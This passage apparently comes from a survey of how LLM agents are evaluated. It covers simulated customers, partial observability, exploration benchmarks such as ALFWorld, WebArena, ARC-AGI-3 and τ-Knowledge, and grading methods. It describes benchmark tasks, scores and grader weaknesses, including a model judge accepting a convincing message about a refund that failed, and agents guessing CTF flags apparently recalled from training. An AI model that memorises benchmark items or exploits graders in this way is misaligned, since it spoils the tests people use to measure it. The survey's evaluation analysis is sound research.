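Many of the errors were harmless breaches of the conversation's format, but some made the agent fail the task. In a retail episode, the agent asked for a final confirmation before changing an order. The simulated user replied "Yes" and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to make the change. In an airline episode, the user was instructed to ask for a human if the outbound flight was unavailable. The flight was unavailable, but the user told the agent to keep searching.

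In all eight telecom errors, the user left to be transferred to a human before the agent had made the transfer. Barres and colleagues credit the tools for the lower error rate, since a user who can read the phone's status has less to invent. Telecom customers' simpler requests may also have helped. Most just want the phone to work, whereas an airline customer can have separate conditions for price, seats, luggage and payment.

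Critical errors by a simulated user make an agent look worse than it is, but user errors can also go unnoticed when the agent passes. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores simulated users separately from agents on tau-bench tasks. In nearly a quarter of the successful episodes, the user broke its instructions, and the most common type of violation had almost no effect on the agent's score. For instance, a user may reveal a fact too early, so the agent doesn't have to ask for it.

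### Real people in the customer's place

A simulated user could follow every instruction and still behave unlike a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 tau-bench tasks, with three people per task. They also ran the tasks with 31 simulated users, and GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

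The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks when people played the customer. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models in that role, reaching as high as 77.8%. The table compares GPT-4o's behaviour as a customer with the participants' behaviour.

| Share of the customer's messages that... | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| contain polite language | 49.0% | 15.3% |
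| express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| switch to a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulated users also tended to put more details into each message than people did. A person might open by asking for help with a return "under Sarah", while a model gives a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, so the agent doesn't need to ask for them. People were more likely to get annoyed when something went wrong, whereas the models politely tried another approach.

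Zhou and colleagues combined these comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. For a behaviour that occurs at rate M in the model and H in people, the similarity is

100 × 2·min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The index averages the scores for four groups of such behaviours with two others, one for how closely the agent's success rate matches its rate with human users and one for how closely the model's ratings of the agent match theirs. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher than GPT-5, so more capable models didn't always simulate customers more realistically.

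Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini act more like a person with a prompt based on what they had learned. Some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The agent did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with people themselves, though it did better with the other models. Zhou and colleagues attributed the worse results to the four models' trouble following complicated instructions.

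In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study on tau-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent and participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Before involving any people, they tried four models as the simulated user, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Two agents' scores on tau-bench can therefore differ by several points only because their developers used different simulated users.

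The human study used 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. The levels were based on how many times the agent had solved a task in five runs with a simulated user, from zero to five. With American participants, the agent's overall success rate was 45.2%, close to the 50% average in simulation, but the rates at individual levels differed from the simulated ones by an average of 15.1 points. The success rate with participants was 30.8% on tasks the agent had never solved in simulation and 39.0% on tasks it had solved in three of the five runs.

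Seshadri and colleagues infer that simulated users understate an agent's success on the hardest tasks and overstate it on moderate ones. Some of this pattern would appear even if simulated and real users were identical. An agent that solves a task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵). If it does, its success rate will probably be higher in a new set of runs, whether the users are simulated or real. A second set of simulated runs on the same 18 tasks would have shown how much of the pattern was due to chance.

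Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained statistically significant after they adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at nearly 19 percentage points, although one of the two dialect groups at that age had only 22 people. Differences between countries were small and not statistically significant. A benchmark with one simulated user can't detect a gap like this between dialects.

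Both studies found lower success with people than with most simulated users, but agents would not necessarily do this badly with real customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the human failures and 40% of the simulated ones. Participants were working from a description of somebody else's problem and could easily miss a detail. A real customer is less likely to forget which item they want to return. But someone who has lost money or missed a flight is also likely to be more upset than a paid participant.

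Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. Their findings cover only customer service, and they warn that programming or medical conversations would need their own comparisons.

### Vague first requests

Tau-bench customers hold some facts back, but their opening request is usually clear enough to act on. Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) made the first request in *ToolTurns* deliberately vague. In one problem, the user has heard that there's "a big game coming up soon" and wants to know when it is. The hidden details are NBA, Los Angeles, Lakers and October. The agent can choose from 48 functions, including basketball data, web search and a geographical database, but it needs to ask which sport and team the user means before it can choose sensibly.

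At each step, the agent can call a tool, send the user a message or finish with an answer. If it asks a question, the simulated user reveals the relevant details. After the answer, the user makes a follow-up request based on the conversation so far, and later a second one. There are 2,620 of these problems. For four of the nine tested agents, the table shows the percentage of requests each one resolved.

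| Agent | First request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 26.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.2 | 51.5 | 49.0 | 24.9 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the best agent, resolving 69.6% of all requests. If its successes were independent, it would complete about 34% of full conversations (0.696³). It actually completed 39.8%, either because some problems are easier throughout or because a good start helps with later requests.

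All nine agents did worse on the follow-ups, but this doesn't necessarily show that they lose track of the conversation, because the grader may be partly responsible. The grader is a language model that sees only the tool results from the current request, so it can mark an agent down for correctly reusing information from an earlier request. Gholami and colleagues haven't measured how much this matters. GPT-OSS-120B declined partly because, in 56.1% of its conversations, it wrote an answer without calling the function that marks a request as finished, so the harness left the request open.

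In the same study, how well an agent conversed was a poor guide to how often it succeeded. A second set of grades covered qualities such as relevance, efficiency and the handling of unclear requests. Across the nine agents, the ranking by these grades had a correlation of only 0.23 with the ranking by success rate. GPT-5.4-mini had the best overall grade but the second-lowest success rate, because it made few tool calls and wrote coherent answers that often didn't resolve the request.

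### Requirements that change

A user may also add to a request, or undermine it, during the conversation. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 490 scenarios on everyday subjects such as travel, health and money. In one, a beginner wants a spreadsheet to track stock. Over several turns the user adds barcode scanning, a link to a payment system, live updates across several shops and demand forecasting, then asks for a schedule to build it all within a couple of months. The request is now for a large software project, so the right answer is to reject the schedule. One model identified the added complexity but still planned the project month by month, and failed.

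The simulated user works in three steps. A language model reads the agent's latest reply and notes what it asked, got right or missed. Fixed rules then determine what the user should do next, such as supply a fact, raise an objection or move on. Finally, a language model puts that response into words. This keeps the user responsive but makes it harder for it to give away the test or go off topic.

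Nine models passed between 42.9% and 59.6% of the scenarios, and Kimi-K3 passed the most. Averages differed widely across the five scenario types.

| What the agent has to do | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Keep track of several requirements despite distractions | 92% |
| Combine requirements from different turns that conflict | 57% |
| Put a firm rule ahead of a preference | 57% |
| Return to an unresolved decision when the user has moved on to details | 25% |
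| Notice that a growing request has become unrealistic | 25% |

Memory alone can't explain the low scores, because models were good at keeping track of requirements. Chen and colleagues also retested scenarios with all the user's facts and the final question in a single prompt. Models then passed many of the scenarios they had consistently failed, and still passed most of those they had consistently passed. In the growing projects, models often recognised the limits at first but then accommodated one addition after another. It seems to be harder for a model to reject a plan that it has helped to build.

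A pass depends on the benchmark's criteria for a good answer, and some users might be happy with an ambitious schedule and a clear warning. Human reviewers audited 100 scenarios and found 87 sound in every respect they checked.

A fixed script for the user would be cheaper and easier to repeat, but the user's messages depend on what the agent has said, so a recorded script carries some of one agent's performance over to the next. To measure this effect, Chen and colleagues took cases where one model had passed and another had failed, and replayed the successful model's user messages to the one that failed. This changed the result to a pass in 45.8% of cases. Replaying messages from a failed conversation to a model that had passed produced a failure 54.2% of the time. Replaying a model's own earlier conversation changed only 3.6% of the results.

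### Replies that arrive incomplete

Sometimes the user supplies a fact but the agent never receives it. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, simulated this by replacing each sentence in the user's replies with "[inaudible]" at a fixed probability. The simulated user still saw the full reply and believed the agent had too. This doesn't change what the user knows or wants, whereas a prompt to "be vague" might.

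The table shows success rates for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on tau2-bench's retail tasks. The columns give the chance of losing each sentence during the test.

| Training | 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 40.5 | 32.0 |
| Ordinary, with complete replies | 53.9 | 51.0 | 41.2 |
| Ordinary, with 40% of sentences lost | 47.1 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| STAGPO, with 40% of sentences lost | 51.0 | 44.8 | 42.7 |

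The model trained on complete replies scored 12.7 points lower when 40% of sentences were missing. Training with incomplete replies did not improve results with incomplete replies, and it worsened results with complete ones.

Asking more questions did little to help. On ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks, Bao and colleagues warned the agent in its prompt that the customer's reply might be incomplete. The agent then asked about five times as often after a lost sentence, but its success rate rose by only 1.9 points without training and fell by 1.2 points with training. Asking a single question at the right moment recovered far more than asking after every gap. The agents were poor at recognising which details they lacked, and listed as missing about half of the details they had already received.

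Bao and colleagues instead propose a training method called STAGPO. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is still missing and what its recent tool calls returned. The training algorithm uses these notes to find turns from different attempts that reached the same situation, and gives more credit to the ones that led to better results. On ToolWOZ, this raised a 2-billion-parameter model's success rate with incomplete replies from 72.0% to 76.8%. In the table above, its advantage over ordinary training with complete replies is only 1.5 points, which could easily be noise.

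### Speaking to the customer

Agents can also miss information on phone calls. Sierra's *τ-voice* turns 278 customer-service tasks into live calls with background noise, varied accents, poor connections and interruptions. If the agent mishears a name, it may not find the account, and then it has to ask for the spelling and try again. The tools, policies and grader are the same as in the text version, so scores on the two versions can be compared directly.

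The best voice agent scored 30% in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026, while the best text agents Sierra used for comparison scored about 85%. Most of the improvement came with a model from xAI that reasons before it speaks. The calls are in English only and use synthetic voices and accents. The simulated caller reads a transcript of the agent's words, so it cannot mishear the agent.

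## Gathering information in partially observable environments

An agent that mishears a caller's name can ask for the spelling. But if nobody knows which drawer a mug is in, the agent has to open drawers until it finds the mug, and a good agent opens as few as possible.

### What counts as partially observable

Xu and colleagues call an environment fully observable if the agent can observe all the information in it. By that definition, a house could count as fully observable, because an agent can look inside every drawer by opening them all. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a clearer test, which is close to Russell and Norvig's idea of effective full observability. A task is fully observable if its description contains every fact the agent needs to make a plan, and partially observable if some of those facts are missing and the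 agent can learn them only by acting.

Partial observability depends on both what the agent has seen and what the task requires. A task is partially observable if two or more states of the environment fit everything the agent has seen so far but require different actions. Fetching a mug from one of four closed drawers is partially observable if the agent doesn't know which drawer holds the mug. Switching on a lamp in plain view on the same dresser is not, because the contents of the drawers don't affect what the agent should do.

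Partial observability is different from randomness. A backgammon player sees the whole board but can't predict the dice. In the drawer search, opening a drawer always has the same effect, but the agent doesn't know where the mug is.

A vague instruction poses a different problem, because the missing information is what the user wants. If the house has two mugs and the user says "bring me the mug", a thorough search will find both but won't show which one to bring. The line between this and hidden facts about the environment is a little blurry. In tau2-bench, the customer's phone is part of the hidden state and the agent learns about it by asking, so a question to the user could count as another way of observing the environment.

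An agent can also lose information it has already found. It may have opened the right drawer ten turns ago, but the harness has since trimmed that turn from the transcript, or the model fails to use the relevant line. The agent could search again, but with better memory it would not need to.

Some of Lemur's labels look doubtful under this definition. Mathematics with a Python interpreter is fully observable, because the answer follows from the question and Python only does the calculation. Lemur's "fully observable" label is harder to defend for Wikipedia search, because a HotpotQA question concerns facts in articles that the agent hasn't opened, and different facts would require different answers. The label would be right for a model that had memorised the articles, so the same question can be fully observable for one model and partially observable for another.

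Whether InterCode's SQL tasks are partially observable depends partly on whether the agent is given the database schema. Yang and colleagues usually left their agents to discover the table names, so their description of the tasks as POMDPs fits. Xu and colleagues supplied the schema, which makes many of the questions fully observable in effect. For example, an agent with the schema can write a query that counts the countries on each continent without seeing any records. But to count the cars made in the United States, it has to know whether the database uses "USA" or "United States", which the schema doesn't show.

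Bash tasks vary in the same way. An agent that has to move a named folder may have nothing to look up. If it has to delete the largest file in a directory, it doesn't know which file that is, but the same single command can find and delete the file in any directory. A powerful enough action can thus make a partially observable task fully observable in effect.

### Searching four drawers

Suppose that a mug is in one of four drawers, A to D, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. An agent that starts with the likeliest drawer and works down will open, on average,

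1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.10 = 1.85 drawers

No other order does better. If a drawer with probability q comes just before one with a higher probability p, swapping them reduces the average by p − q, so any order with such a pair can be improved. The table compares searching from most to least probable with some worse ways to search.

| How the agent searches | Average openings | Chance of success within two openings |
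|---|---|---|
| Likeliest drawer first | 1.85 | 75% |
| Random order | 2.5 | 50% |
| Least likely drawer first | 3.15 | 25% |
| Random drawer each time, forgetting which it has opened | 4 | 44% |

If drawer A is empty, B becomes the best choice. An agent that forgot the result would still believe A was the most likely drawer. If it always chose the most likely drawer, it would keep opening A and fail half the time.

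The best order also depends on how many actions each drawer takes to open. Suppose A has a stiff lock and takes three actions, while the others take one. The agent should then rank the drawers by probability divided by number of actions, which puts B (0.25) ahead of A (0.17). Starting with B takes 3.6 actions on average, compared with 3.85 for starting with A.

With a limit of two openings, even a perfect agent fails a quarter of the time, so a failed search doesn't necessarily mean the agent made a mistake. The difference between the 75% and 50% success rates comes entirely from knowing where the mug is likely to be. In a realistic house, a language model can get this from common sense. If a benchmark placed objects at random, common sense wouldn't help, and the agent would only need to avoid checking the same place twice.

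### ALFWorld, WebArena and InterCode-CTF

Xu and colleagues used three environments to test exploration in 2023. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebArena | InterCode-CTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 21.64 | 1.72 | 9.00 |
| CodeLlama-34B-Instruct | 37.31 | 4.06 | 16.00 |
| Lemur-70B-Chat | 59.70 | 5.30 | 22.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.79 | 7.38 | 11.00 |
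| GPT-4 | 84.33 | 10.59 | 37.00 |

(The paper's text gives Lemur-Chat 5.79 on WebArena instead of 5.30, a difference of four tasks.)

ALFWorld turns the visual household tasks of an older benchmark, ALFRED, into text. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives an example in which the agent starts in the middle of a room, reads a list of furniture that includes an armchair and a coffee table, and has to put a pillow in the armchair. The list leaves out what each piece contains, so the agent usually has to search first.

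GPT-4 completed 113 of the 134 tasks (84.33%). Huang and colleagues rebuilt the environment in 2026 with five rooms, 15 places to put things and 15 movable objects. The agent has to move one object to a place in another room, and the description doesn't include the locations of the objects or the connections between rooms. Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a single graphics processor, solved all 100 problems when it wrote its own plans, and DeepSeek-Flash solved 98 to 100 of them. These scores aren't comparable with GPT-4's, because the rebuilt tasks involve no heating or cleaning and the agent can recover from up to 19 failed attempts. But finding household objects in a text environment no longer seems difficult, even for fairly small models.

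Researchers still use the original ALFWorld to compare ways of remembering what an agent has seen. *NeSyFS* (Xu and Fekri, 2026) replaces the full transcript with a knowledge graph of short facts, such as which object is in which drawer, and deletes outdated facts. The graph is roughly equivalent to the belief that a robot maintains in a POMDP, but without the probabilities.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes a shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code and a system for managing an online store, all filled with data from real websites. The agent also has a map, a calculator, a scratchpad, a copy of Wikipedia and some user manuals. It sees the address and content of the page it has open and a list of its other tabs, but it has to go to any other part of the sites to see what is there.

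One of WebArena's 812 tasks is to find when the user last bought shampoo, so the agent has to go through the order history and open individual orders. In a longer task, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, look up their locations on the map, plan a route between them and write it into a file on the code-sharing site. The sites respond to each action in a fixed way, and the harness can reset them, so two agents face the same search.

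People solved 78.24% of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues' best GPT-4 agent solved 14.41%, compared with 10.59% in Xu and colleagues' run. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the models were weak at active exploration and at recovering from failure. Format was also part of the problem, since Xu and colleagues got better results when models wrote their clicks and keystrokes as Python function calls, even though the agent could see only the same information as before.

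These scores are now far out of date, and many researchers have stopped using the full set of tasks. *WebATLAS* (2025) and several other web-agent projects use WebArena-Lite, a subset of 165 tasks that passed a quality check. *WebATLAS* treats the human success rate of 78% as evidence that many of the original tasks are impossible. Some may well be, but people also misread questions and miss things on a page, so the 22% of tasks that people failed can't all count as faulty.

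InterCode-CTF has 100 puzzles from a computer security competition for high-school students, each with a hidden string, or "flag", to find. GPT-4 solved 40% in the original run and 37% in Xu and colleagues' run. By December 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues had solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%), with up to five attempts at each (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024).

Turtayev and colleagues had left out 15 tasks, mostly because they relied on internet resources that no longer existed. The previous best agent had solved 72 of the full 100. If it solved none of the 15, its score on the remaining tasks would be 85%, so the real improvement may have been about 10 points instead of 23. Some models may also have seen the answers in training. Turtayev and colleagues noticed agents guessing flags that belonged to other tasks, and when they told an agent to submit flags without solving anything,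 it got nine right. Seven of those tasks were easy enough to solve in a turn or two, so the test didn't show whether the agent had memorized the flags. If an agent remembers a flag, it doesn't have to search for it, and the task doesn't measure exploration.

### Exploring a map and reaching a goal

All three environments combine searching with other skills, such as knowing how to use a microwave or fill in a web form. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tests searching with almost none of these other skills. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a map of 19 by 21 squares, most of which start out as question marks. Each move reveals the five-by-five area around the agent, and these squares stay visible.

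The agent has up to 400 moves in each of two tasks. In the exploration task, it has to reveal the whole map. In the navigation task, it knows where the goal is but not which walls are in the way. Sandfuchs and colleagues ran nine models on three maps, and the table shows results for five of them on the two harder maps. The prompts included five example moves.

| Model | Medium map revealed | Medium goal reached | Hard map revealed | Hard goal reached |
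|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% (44 moves) | 100% | 100% (32 moves) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.9% | 100% (46) | 45.2% | 100% (40) |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 83.2% | 100% (50) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.6% | 7.7% (183) | 51.6% | 53.8% (123) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.9% | 0% | 21.1% | 0% |
| Random moves | 45.8% | 3.0% (316) | 35.6% | 7.8% (283) |

Models that were good at navigating to a goal were not always good at exploring, and vice versa. GPT-OSS-120B always reached the goal on the hard map, but revealed less than half of the same map when its only task was to explore. On the medium map, GPT-5-mini revealed every square when exploring but never reached the goal when navigating. That map has several shallow dead ends, so an agent that keeps heading straight for a visible goal may get stuck in them.

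Without the examples in the prompt, five of the nine models revealed less of the hard map than random moves did. Weaker models tended to go up and to the right, get caught in a corner and repeat the same moves, sometimes more than 100 times. The harness showed them only the current and previous maps, neither of which records where the agent has been, so some of this looping may be a memory problem. Sandfuchs and colleagues tried longer histories, but say that these also led to confusion and loops.

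The shortest routes are 25 moves on the medium map and 24 on the hard one, so GPT-5's routes were 76% and 33% longer. Sandfuchs and colleagues describe this as a persistent efficiency gap, but only an agent that can see the whole map can reliably take the shortest route. They didn't compare GPT-5 with conventional search programs that work with a partly revealed map, so we can't tell how much of the gap a good explorer could have avoided.

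Huang and colleagues do make such a comparison for another environment, Coin Collector, in which an agent looks for a route through nine rooms. A program with the full map needed an average of 4.09 actions. A simple program that always went to the nearest unvisited room made no errors but needed 7.15, or 75% more. The two environments are too different to apply that figure to GPT-5, but it shows that an agent without a map can need many more actions even when it searches sensibly.

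### Acting on a guess

An agent that lacks a fact can look for it, or it can assume an answer and plan with that. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches. In Coin Collector, the agent knows which room it is in and which room has the coin, but not how the rooms connect. A conservative agent plans only as far as it has seen, moves into a new room and plans again. An aggressive agent assumes the missing connections, writes a complete plan and revises it when a move fails.

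Some aggressive agents also received accurate statistics about the maps, for example, that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of them. The table averages the results for agents that wrote their plans directly. Three models played Coin Collector, and two completed all 100 of the rebuilt ALFWorld problems.

| Environment and approach | Problems solved | Failed attempts per problem | Calls to the model per problem |
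|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Collector, conservative | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Coin Collector, aggressive | 99–100% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Coin Collector, aggressive with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| ALFWorld, conservative | 100% | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| ALFWorld, aggressive | 98–100% | 2.8 | 3.7 |

All these agents had similar success rates, but they differed in how many calls and failed moves they made. Guessing without statistics saved few calls on Coin Collector and led to many more failed moves, while guessing with good statistics reduced the number of calls by about 40% compared with the conservative approach. Huang and colleagues recommend guessing when mistakes do little harm and the agent has reliable background knowledge, as on a familiar website where it can undo a wrong click. They recommend the conservative approach for tasks such as laboratory procedures, where a mistake could ruin the experiment.

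The best agent in the drawer example uses the probabilities to decide where to look first, but doesn't plan as though the mug were certainly there. Huang and colleagues didn't test an agent like this, because their conservative agents never received the statistics. It might well have made few failed moves with few calls. They acknowledge that testing such agents would help separate the value of the information from the value of committing to a guess.

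The models also relied too much on the statistics. This happened in a second group of agents, which translated each problem into PDDL, a formal planning language, and used a separate program to find the plan. With the statistics, the aggressive version of the Gemini-3-Flash agent contradicted known connections more often, with 0.79 such failures per problem compared with 0.47 without them. It sometimes put a likely connection back into its description of the map after observing that the connection didn't exist.

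The same group shows that a failure can look like poor exploration but have another cause. DeepSeek-Flash's conservative version solved 99% of the problems with every connection hidden, but only 69% with everything visible. It often failed to update its own location in the PDDL file. Agents had only one attempt in the visible condition, so one such mistake meant failure, whereas with hidden connections they had nine or more attempts and could recover.

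### Games without instructions

Unlike the agent in Coin Collector, the agent in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) has to work out what it is looking for and what its actions do. The benchmark is a set of 135 small games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The official prompt tells the agent only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

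This goes beyond partial observability in the usual sense. Even if the screen shows the entire state, the agent doesn't know the transition function or the reward. The definition still applies if one treats the rules as part of the hidden state. Many sets of rules are consistent with the first screen and call for different actions, so the agent has to try things to find out which rules apply.

The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that outside knowledge would be of little help. Each game has several levels, and the first is an easy introduction. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered including it only if at least two of them finished the whole game. On later levels, random play should win no more than once in 10,000 tries. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are meant to have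 different mechanics from the public games.

The score depends on the number of actions. If a person needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the level's score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here h, the human baseline, is the upper-median action count among the people who completed the level, which is the third-best count if four or five people did. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. In practice, the foundation stops an agent at five times the baseline, where the score would be only 4%.

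Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 5 a weight of 5, and the game's score is

E = min(Σ weights of completed levels / 15, Σ (weight × S) / 15)

Suppose an agent completes the first three levels with twice as many actions as the human baseline. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10%. If it matched the baseline on those levels, it would get 6/15, or 40%. The first term in the formula prevents it from getting more than that by being exceptionally fast on easy levels. The total score is the average over all games.

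When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%. Researchers disagreed about what these low scores meant. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) attributes them to a lack of "epistemic discipline" rather than weak reasoning, but its main experiment is poor evidence for this. On five public games, an agent that explored scored 0.529 and an agent that didn't explore scored zero, but the second agent took no actions because its planner couldn't start without a hypothesis.

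*DiG-bench* (2026) suggests that much of the difficulty came from the visual grids. It rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close to the originals as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro then averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. However, some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, so the text versions may have been easier in other ways too.

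The ARC Prize Foundation argues that perception wasn't the limiting factor. With a harness that researchers had designed around some of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, using the same kind of input. But it stayed at 0% on another. Such a harness may also help a model interpret the screen as well as choose its actions, so this evidence doesn't rule out the explanation from *DiG-bench*.

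The public games are also a weak test of exploration. *Explore Before You Solve* classifies all 25 as "reachable" by strategies without intelligent exploration. The foundation agrees that they are easier and doesn't accept scores on them as a measure of progress. The official results come from private games, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

Those results rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% later that month and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. In November, GPT-6.2 reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%. Smaller models are still far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%. The test can therefore still distinguish weak explorers from strong ones, but it can no longer rank the best.

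ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run in a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. On average it used about half as many. It kept track of objects, rules and unfinished plans by writing compact notes in its own shorthand. Without this harness, its best score was much lower.

The foundation found that once a leading model understood a game's mechanics, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected models to need far more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. The complex scoring formula may therefore add less than its designers hoped, at least for models that don't rely on trying everything. The formula also excludes cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games in that set, while human participants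 received roughly $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### Finding the right policy and the right tool

An agent has to infer the rules of an ARC game from how the game behaves, while a company's rules are more likely to be in a document that the agent hasn't read. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends tau-bench with a fictional bank whose policies, products and procedures fill 698 documents, or about 195,000 tokens. Its 97 tasks require information from an average of 18.6 documents per task.

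Some of the tools are hidden as well. The agent starts with 14, and another 51 appear only in the documents. The agent has to find a tool's name and arguments there before it can use the tool.

In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and also raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending. An agent that handles the requests in the order given will fail, and it can discover this only by reading both policies and noticing how they interact.

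An agent could fail such a task because it never found the policy or because it found the policy and misapplied it. To separate these causes, Shi and colleagues also tested the agent when it was given exactly the documents it needed. The table compares these results with those from searching the documents through a command line, the best search method on average. The last column shows the drop in score as a share of the score with documents supplied.

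| Model | Documents supplied | Agent has to search | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 24.7% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3% | 20.6% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.8% | 22.4% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 15.7% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 32.7% | 25.5% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 15.7% | 11.6% | 26% |

Agents had more trouble using the documents than finding them. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 75.3% of the tasks when it had to search and 60.3% when it was given the right documents, so supplying them removed only a fifth of its failures. Finding the documents was still a serious problem, which this comparison understates because it doesn't count search failures on tasks where the agent would have misapplied the policy anyway. When models had to search, they lost between a fifth and a half of the tasks they could handle with the documents supplied.

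GPT-5.2 with high reasoning scored highest when models had to search for the documents, although four other models did better when the documents were supplied. Its score dropped the least when it had to search, but it took about nine times as long as Opus 4.5 to complete tasks, with nearly the same success rate.

Shi and colleagues also put all 698 documents into the prompt of models that had room for them. The best success rate was only about 12%, less than half of what GPT-5.2 achieved by searching, apparently because the models couldn't pick out the relevant policies. Without any documents, the average success rate was about 2%, mostly from two tasks that check whether an agent invents an answer when there isn't one.

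What an agent finds with a search tool depends on the queries it writes. With the same tool, Opus 4.5 found 57% of the documents it needed, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning found 28%. Agents also searched for the wrong thing because they guessed at what a request left out. When a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and never looked at the other accounts. About 23% of the failures involved inefficient searching or assumptions like this.

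In a later update, Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) reports a score of 37.4% for GPT-5.5, which could choose among several search methods. That is close to the best result from March with the documents supplied, although OpenAI has released several newer models since. GPT-5.5 made about half as many searches per task as GPT-5.2 (9.1 versus 19.4), and its queries were more specific. According to Sierra, the weakest agents searched only once, at the beginning, while the strongest searched again whenever the customer brought up something new, for instance to find the right procedure for a customer who was getting frustrated.

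## How a single attempt is scored

When an episode ends, a grader decides whether the agent succeeded, usually from incomplete evidence. A bank's database can show that the agent filed a dispute, but not whether the agent explained the consequences to the customer. A transcript can describe a transfer that never went through. Each kind of grader therefore fails some correct attempts and passes some incorrect ones.

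### Five ways to grade a refund

Suppose a customer's kettle arrives broken and the customer wants the $40 refunded to the original card. The agent has to verify the customer's identity, find the order, get the customer's explicit confirmation and issue the refund. The table gives invented examples of how five common graders could go wrong.

| Grader | What it checks | A correct attempt it rejects | A wrong attempt it accepts |
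|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The agent's last message contains "40.00" | The agent issues the refund and writes "forty dollars" | The agent promises $40.00 but never issues the refund |
| Final database | The database is identical to a target | The agent issues the refund and adds a harmless note to the account | The agent issues the refund without asking for confirmation |
| Assertions | A $40 refund exists with the status "processed" | The agent issues the refund, but the status is still "pending" | The agent issues the refund and also cancels another order |
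| List of actions | Every call in a reference solution appears in the episode | The agent finds the order by email address instead of order number | The agent makes all the right calls, then refunds the kettle again |
| Model judge | A language model reads the transcript and decides | The agent takes an unusual route that the judge misunderstands | The refund fails, but the agent's closing message is convincing |

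Matching the final answer works well when the answer is the whole task, as in MINT's mathematics problems. It is a weak test of a refund, so tau-bench combines it with a comparison of databases. Yao and colleagues define the reward as

r = r_action × r_output

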